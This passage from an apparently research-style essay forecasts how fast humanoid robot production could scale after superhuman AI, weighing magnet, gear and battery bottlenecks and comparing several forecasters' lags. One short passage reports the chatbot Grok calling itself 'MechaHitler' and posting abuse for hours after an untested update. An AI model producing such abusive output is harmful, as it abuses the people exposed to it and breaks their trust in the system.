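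If half of AI 2027's million robots a month came from American zones, those zones would make six million a year. Alden estimates that refiners outside China produce about 7.8 million kg a year of neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. The American robots would need 5.5 million kg a year, or 71% of that supply. They would also need slightly more magnets than factories outside China now make. America could sustain this for one year by taking magnets from other industries, but it couldn't keep expanding production that way.

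A stockpile is the cheapest protection. The IEA estimates that it would cost about $200 million a year to run one that held a year's worth of exposed rare earth and magnet imports for every country outside China. That would meet the needs of present industries, not the demand from building millions of robots, but a government that expected superintelligence could buy more in advance.

### How long a supply chain outside China would take

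New mines usually take more than a decade to open, but existing ones can expand sooner. Brazil's Serra Verde, the only significant source of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium outside Asia, has been producing since 2024 and aims to reach 6.4 million kg of mixed rare-earth oxides a year by the end of 2027. Mines outside China and Myanmar already produce about twice as much of the lighter rare earths as refiners outside China can process.

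The shortage of refineries and magnet factories is therefore more urgent. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, including their planned expansions, to meet about a quarter of the rest of the world's demand for refining in 2035 and less than a fifth of its demand for magnets. New plants often wait several years for equipment. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), only one company outside China sells the machines for *grain-boundary diffusion*, a process that lets magnets withstand heat with less dysprosium. Its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. After the equipment arrives, engineers still need time to adjust the process until the magnets meet customers' standards.

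Superintelligence could help a lot with these adjustments, because the main obstacle is knowledge that Chinese companies have gained from decades of practice. It could also design machines to replace the ones that China won't sell. A factory would still have to build those machines, so a new magnet industry would probably take at least a year, even with very good engineers. Any part that needed a new mine would take longer.

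### What better designers could change

Robot makers can avoid many of the scarce parts by accepting a somewhat worse robot.

| Change | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths | Nearly all the rare earths outside the hands | Motors are about 30% heavier for the same torque, and bulkier |
| Motors without permanent magnets | All magnets | The robot needs power to hold still, so it runs hotter and drains its battery, and it uses more copper |
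| Higher gear ratios | Up to about half of the magnets | More precise gearboxes |
| Low-ratio planetary gears | Strain-wave gears | More play, and up to 4.5 kg of magnets |
| Cycloidal gears | Strain-wave gears | More vibration at high speed, and high manufacturing costs |
| Ball screws or rotary joints in the legs | Roller screws | Probably lower loads, or heavier joints |
| Wheels and simple grippers | Most leg and hand actuators | No stairs, and less dexterity |
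| Power cables | Most of the battery | Less freedom to move |

Ferrite is the most promising replacement for rare-earth magnets. If a robot's motors weighed 15 kg, switching them all to ferrite would add only about 4.5 kg. Fingers have little room for bigger motors, but Alden says hands account for only a modest share of a robot's magnets. Motors without permanent magnets suit cars better than robots, because a robot often has to hold its arm still under load. But if carmakers switched to motors without permanent magnets, robot makers could use the rare-earth magnets that would have gone into cars.

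Manufacturers are already reducing the amount of magnet in each robot. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* forecasts that production of industrial robots will grow 15% in 2026 but their magnet use will grow only 9%, which means about 5% less magnet per robot. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30%. Superintelligent designers could probably make larger cuts, since choosing the weakest magnet that will work in each joint is mostly calculation.

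Recent demonstrations of new motors are harder to assess. In *First US humanoid pure-play IPO*, Adamas describes a 2026 motor with 22% more torque per kilogram than a benchmark. This would allow smaller motors, but the makers haven't disclosed how much rare earth the magnets contain. Roland Berger thinks axial-flux motors, a flat and powerful type, and cycloidal gears both need another one to three years to mature.

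Simpler robot designs are further along. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026) describes patents from the American company Figure for a robot whose 42 actuators come in only seven designs, so one factory could make many identical units. Another Figure patent describes a design that removes a joint in the trunk and bends at the hips instead. For factory work, companies can also leave out the legs, as AgiBot already does in some robots.

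The choice of gears depends on whether strain-wave gears or magnets are scarcer. Western humanoids tend to use strain-wave gears with small magnets, while Chinese ones often use simple planetary gears with large magnets, because magnets are cheap in China. If all 12 million robots used the Chinese design, with 4.5 kg of magnets each, they would need 18% of world magnet output but no strain-wave gears. They would also need hundreds of millions of planetary gears, but automatic car gearboxes contain similar ones, so many more suppliers could learn to make them.

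This makes gearboxes less of an obstacle than the table suggests, at least for anyone who can buy Chinese magnets. It also helps explain why experts disagree about them. McKinsey puts strain-wave gears among the parts most likely to run short, while Alden says precision gears are not a bottleneck for Western robot makers. Alden's view is plausible at today's volumes of tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but it is little evidence about whether gears would limit production of millions.

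Taking parts from car production helps most with batteries, bearings and power electronics. It helps less with magnets. An average electric car contains 1.4 kg of magnets, less than half of what a robot needs, so the magnets from all the electric cars sold in 2025 would be enough for only about nine million robots. But car magnets contain more dysprosium, so the dysprosium from one electric car would be enough for about 1.2 robots.

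### Which parts would cause the longest delays

The ranking below is a judgement based on how much each part's output would have to grow, how long it takes to add capacity and how easily designers could avoid using the part. It assumes that robot makers can buy parts from any country.

| Rank | A million robots a month | A billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Precision gears and roller screws | Gears and screws, and the machines that make them |
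| 2 | Hands, with their force and touch sensors | Rare-earth magnets |
| 3 | Rare-earth magnets | Hands, with their force and touch sensors |
| 4 | Onboard computers | Batteries and lithium |
| 5 | Batteries | Onboard computers |

At a million robots a month, gears and screws are the most limiting parts because their makers would have to grow most. Growing gearbox output 24-fold would take about 14 months if it doubled every three months, and more than two years if it doubled every six. Designs with planetary gears and wheels could shorten this to the time car suppliers need to retool. Hands rank second only because the first factory robots could use grippers. If the robots needed fingers with a sense of touch, hands would probably cause the longest delay.

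If America and China stopped trading, American zones would instead run short of magnets first, and they couldn't use bigger magnets to reduce the number of gears they need. They could switch to ferrite magnets in most joints, but only if they had already designed and tested the heavier motors that ferrite requires.

At a billion robots a year, gearbox output would have to double 11 times, which is too much for any plan based on existing suppliers. Companies would have to build machine tools that make more machine tools, and robots could do much of that work. Magnet output would have to double only three or four times, but this depends on mines and separation plants as well as factories. If ferrite replaced 80% of the rare-earth magnets, a billion robots would need about 2 times today's magnet output instead of 11 times. Battery output would have to double about once, or more if robots wore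 batteries out quickly. The battery industry already supplies 21 million electric cars a year, so it should manage this sooner than gear makers could manage 11 doublings. Computers are the least certain part, because robot makers would compete with AI data centres for chips unless small, cheap processors were good enough to control the robots.

A company could shorten the longest of these delays by ordering grinding machines and gear-cutting tools before it had superintelligence. These machines can make parts for many different robots, so the company could order them before finishing its robot design. If the AI arrived late, it could resell them or use them for other work.

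## Forecasters and scenario writers who expect a longer delay

Some people who have thought carefully about robots expect them to take much longer than *AI 2027* or Aschenbrenner suggest. Their forecasts are hard to compare with the shorter ones because most have a later endpoint than the production of a million robots a month, and some start from today or from a finished robot instead of from an AI milestone.

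### When could AI survive without people?

In the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems will become *self-sufficient*, meaning able to keep running and copying themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

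Self-sufficiency is much harder to achieve than mass production. Robots would have to mine quartz, make chips from it, build power plants and repair everything, including each other. Cotra adds in Planned Obsolescence that the AIs would need to find new materials as existing ones ran out, and protect themselves from threats like geomagnetic storms. Factories could make a million robots a month for years before any of this was possible.

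Both forecasts count from the present, so neither is an estimate of the delay between superhuman AI and capable robots. Cotra came closer to giving one when she told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks such AIs could use human labour to build robots, and that robots might be doing all the work of making more AIs "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years". This puts her among the forecasters who expect a short delay. Her dates are later than those in AI 2027 mainly because she expects the AI itself to arrive later.

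Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. If self-sufficiency comes at about the end of that build-up, his median of 50 years implies that the prototype is 30 to 40 years away, so most of his delay comes before mass production starts.

Lee has also said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. In that case, very capable AI would exist for 20 to 30 years before anyone had a good enough robot. His main reasons for expecting robots to take so long are that today's robots handle objects badly, wear out too soon and cost too much to repair, and that physical technology has usually taken longer than people expected. He also suggests that the human body may depend on a kind of technology that engineers don't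 have. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build fingers that heal, or a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He thinks smart enough AI would probably find a solution, though it might take decades.

Cotra and Lee hardly disagree about manufacturing. Cotra asks Lee to imagine factories making 1,000 robots as good as a human body in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. If output kept doubling, the total would pass 100 million in the 17th year and a billion in the 20th, which is within Lee's range. If output instead grew fourfold each year, close to the recent rate for humanoids, the total would pass 100 million in the 10th year and a billion in the 11th. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once production is growing.

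### Brains, bodies and repairs

Cotra thinks poor AI is the main problem with today's humanoids. If so, better software would make the existing designs worth copying, and production is already growing. Lee thinks the bodies are nowhere near good enough, in which case today's production is weak evidence of when capable robots will arrive. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that robot hands might get round the problem of touch by combining several kinds of sensor, as self-driving cars do when they add lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

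Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. A million robots a month would then need only usable hands. His stronger objection is about reliability and repair. The human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. An AI could keep replacing such robots if it needed only a thousand bodies, but not if it needed tens of millions.

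Lee's main example is the delivery robot company Starship. Six years before the debate, he went to see its robots at George Mason University, where they delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from common. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a combination of low profit margins, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and the engineering required to make them more reliable.

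Starship's delivery robots are good evidence that a working robot doesn't guarantee fast growth, but each one saves only the cost of delivering a lunch, so investors had little reason to hurry. Collier suggested that automating chip factories would be far more profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the workers would save their wages without necessarily making the machines run faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. In AI 2027, governments in an arms race also pay for the robots, so low margins would matter less.

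Lee's other example is self-driving cars. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but people who tried to extrapolate how long it would take to reach 99.99% could not predict it well. Brooks says things still go wrong, as when a Waymo dropped him off in the wrong place even though he had spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support. He thinks making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

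Cotra says poor AI was the main obstacle for self-driving cars too. If so, the years they took to get from 99% to 99.99% are weak evidence for a long delay before capable robots, because much of that time went on software research that superhuman AI researchers could speed up. The years Waymo now needs to build more cars and get approval to run them are stronger evidence, since better software wouldn't remove the need for either.

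### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run every factory. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies will probably have trained AI systems on this work already, because automating it would be profitable. She adds that the AIs might learn well enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her ten-year forecast assumes that companies automate physical work alongside software, so the AIs would have some training to build on.

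This problem is much smaller for mass production than for self-sufficiency, because the specialists would still be alive. They could teach the AIs, and workers with cameras could record what they do. The problem would be greatest where the specialists worked for the other side in an arms race. American magnet factories, for instance, would lack the practical knowledge that Chinese companies have built up over decades.

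### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to buy cheap, specialised robots that do 90% of a task and to pay people to do the rest, such as carrying over a box of parts. He thinks automation could eventually reach 95–99% of a job. On this view, physical output could grow enormously while humanoid robots remained rare.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over more of the remaining work, and she compares this with the history of software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but models learned conversation, coding and essay writing at around the same time, once developers trained them on a very broad range of text. The comparison depends on robot data becoming similarly broad, which would require many more robots or a great deal of video of people at work.

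Lee thinks an AI civilisation would still need tens of millions of people, but he agrees that AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces. He expects a society run this way to be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people can. The last 1% therefore delays the end of human work much more than it delays production of a million robots a month, because the new factories could employ people for the jobs that robots couldn't finish.

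### A slower scenario from 2025

L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future* (2025) two months before AI 2027. In his scenario, AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed from about 2028. By 2030 they are far better than humans at maths and coding, but only about as good at long projects with no clear measure of success.

| Year | Robots in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Slightly clumsy humanoids can almost do common household and factory jobs |
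| 2029 | OpenAI launches a household robot and delivers about 15,000 |
| 2031 | OpenAI reaches a rate of a million a year, about half of the household market, and several million other general-purpose robots are sold |
| 2033 | Companies ship about 40 million humanoids |
| 2035 | The robots shipped that year can do the work of 1.1 billion people |

Robot production grows about fourfold a year and reaches 40 million in 2033. That implies roughly ten million in 2032, so production would reach a million a month during that year, about four years after AIs take over AI research. The delay is three times as long as in AI 2027's race ending. If each robot still did the work of two people in 2035, as in 2033, companies would be shipping 550 million robots a year by then and a billion a year in about 2036.

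In the scenario, robots are delayed partly because they need data from many real places, and getting fleets of them into those places is slow. AI also can't build huge factories instantly, especially given the raw materials they need, and land and energy are scarce, mostly because of regulation. AI only about doubles the speed of robot development in the late 2020s, whereas AI 2027 assumes a fivefold speed-up in converting factories.

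One reader of L Rudolf L's scenario thought AI progress in it seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that AI research keeps getting faster in the scenario, but people hardly notice because almost nothing is limited by raw intelligence any more. The reader still expected a robot economy to be growing about as fast as grass within a year or two, even after allowing for physical bottlenecks.

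Some of the scenario's early figures already look low. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped more than half as many robots in the first half of 2026 alone as the 15,000 the scenario imagines for OpenAI, although AgiBot's robots can't do general housework.

### More robots than people by 2045

*Android Dreams* (2025), an essay by someone who worked on robot AI at Tesla and the start-up Dyna, predicts *embodied general intelligence* by 2031. The term means roughly AI that can control robots across a wide range of physical tasks. The launch post, which Gold reproduces in *Research Notes*, predicts that robots will outnumber humans by 2045, and the essay predicts that they will then account for half of the world's GDP.

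The author calls robotics the hardest domain of AI but thinks several new strategies offer a clear path to solving it. The 14-year period from 2031 to 2045 looks long partly because it runs until there are about nine billion robots. It also starts when AI can already control robots, so it leaves out any time between the arrival of superhuman AI researchers and the arrival of AI that can control robots.

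If there were ten million capable robots in 2031, reaching nine billion by 2045 would take about ten doublings, one every 17 months. The number of robots would be growing by a million a month after about two years. If there were only one million in 2031, reaching that rate would take four or five years. The forecast for 2045 is therefore compatible with a fairly short wait for mass production.

### Slow adoption

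In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes limits on speed at every stage between inventing a method and using it throughout the economy. Researchers concentrate on the same few ideas. Developers then have to turn a capable system into a reliable product, and users have to learn to work with it. Organisations, laws and social norms also have to change.

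He argues that AI can no longer improve much by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Wider use would improve the product, and a better product would encourage wider use. He points out that self-driving took decades. Having to learn by doing is a serious problem for robots, because much of the data they need can come only from physical work. But a company could collect that data in its own factories, as Tesla plans to do, long before the rest of the economy adopted robots.

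Narayanan also compares AI with the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Humanoids should require less rearrangement because they can use equipment designed for people. Specialised robots would require more, although a new factory in a special economic zone would have no old layout to change.

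Slow adoption is a better argument against robots soon doing most of the world's work than against production reaching a million robots a month. The first few million robots could go to robot factories, mines and armies, and households and small businesses could adopt them later.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would be so capable that present calculations about what AI can't do would no longer matter. This may be true of limits on skill, but it doesn't show how quickly a superintelligence could build a gear factory or finish a wear test.

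AI Futures Project also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will stay slow in "high-consequence tasks". Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This shows that companies and users can be reckless with a chatbot, but using Grok didn't require buying a machine or working beside one. A company can also withdraw a bad update in minutes, but by then a robot may already have injured someone.

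Cotra's answer is more relevant to robots. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. The industry is keen on new technology and not heavily regulated, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly. She also expects that earlier AI systems would have automated much of the supply chain by then. Her estimate covers only adoption, not the time needed to develop the robots.

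Another critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. By the same reasoning, the slow entry of robots into factories in 2025 and 2026 does not by itself show that robots will spread as past technologies did.

### The lags compared

Each row keeps the writer's own start and end events. A lag marked "calculated" comes from dates in the scenario.

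| Writer | Counted from | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superhuman AI researcher | A million robots a month | 16 months (calculated) |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superhuman AI researcher | A million robots a month (projected) | about 10 months (calculated) |
| Kokotajlo, replying to Todd | Superintelligence | A billion robots a year | about a year |
| Aschenbrenner | Probably superintelligence | Probably robots that can build factories | at most "a few years" |
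| Shulman | An intelligence explosion | A billion robots a year | no number |
| Todd | Start of plant conversion, with superintelligence | A billion robots a year | 6 months to 2.5 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | A perfect humanoid robot | Millions of humanoids | "years", no number |
| Binder | Human-level AI | Production of tens of millions of robots | "a few years", no number |
| Denain and Rivière | Surge in demand at the end of 2027, without superintelligence | 5–10 million robots a year | 3 years |
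| Cotra | AI better than top experts at remote work | Self-sufficient AI | 1 year to "a couple" |
| Lee | Prototype with all human physical abilities | 100 million or a billion robots | 10–20 years |
| L Rudolf L | AIs doing AI research, about 2028 | A million robots a month | about 4 years (calculated) |
| *Android Dreams* | Embodied general intelligence, 2031 | More robots than people | 14 years (calculated) |
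| Nautilus reviewer | AI that outsmarts people | A robot revolution | "decades", no number |
| Brooks | September 2025, with human researchers | Profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity | more than 10 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The present | Transformative effects of AI | "decades", no number for robots |
| Alexander, Lifland and Halstead | none given | none given | no number |

Averaging these lags would be meaningless because they end at different events, from a useful robot hand to a civilisation without people. The forecasts disagree less when measured to the same event. If production of Lee's robots started at 1,000 a year, as in Cotra's example, it would reach a million a month about 14 years after the prototype with output doubling each year, or seven years with output quadrupling. But someone would first have to build the prototype, which Lee's forecast implies could take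 decades.

The table also contains fewer independent opinions than rows. Shulman, Todd, Kokotajlo and AI 2027 all rely on converting car factories. Kokotajlo repeats the argument in an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, in which he expects a robot economy "in months". Android Dreams cites Situational Awareness and AI 2027 as inspirations, and Cotra recommends Davidson's work on how AI could automate its own supply chain. The forecasters who expect a longer delay share sources too. Lee says some of his ideas about hands probably came from Brooks, and Lee, Brooks and Narayanan all use self-driving cars as evidence.

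Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the slow and fast camps start from different rules of thumb, and that she leans towards the fast side. The slow camp notes that rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, even as electricity, computers and the internet arrived. The fast camp notes that growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. More debate is unlikely to settle the matter, because each camp can explain away the other's arguments. The slow camp thinks every generation expects a revolution and overlooks what will go wrong, while the fast camp thinks the obstacles sceptics name would only lower the peak rate of growth.

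Even agreement about AI can be superficial. On a conference panel, Cotra heard seven of ten speakers predict that by 2030 AI would do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she asked about this, some said AGI really meant something much milder.

Nobody has a track record of predicting how soon capable robots would follow superhuman AI, and some forecasts about today's robots have been wrong in both directions. Omdia's 2024 forecast of humanoid shipments was far too low, while Musk's schedule for Optimus was too optimistic. Forecasters' judgement can identify obstacles that a model leaves out, such as Starship's low margins or the skills of a few thousand chip workers. It is much less useful for choosing between a delay of two years and one of ten, because that depends on how fast a superintelligence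 could do physical work, which nobody has yet observed.
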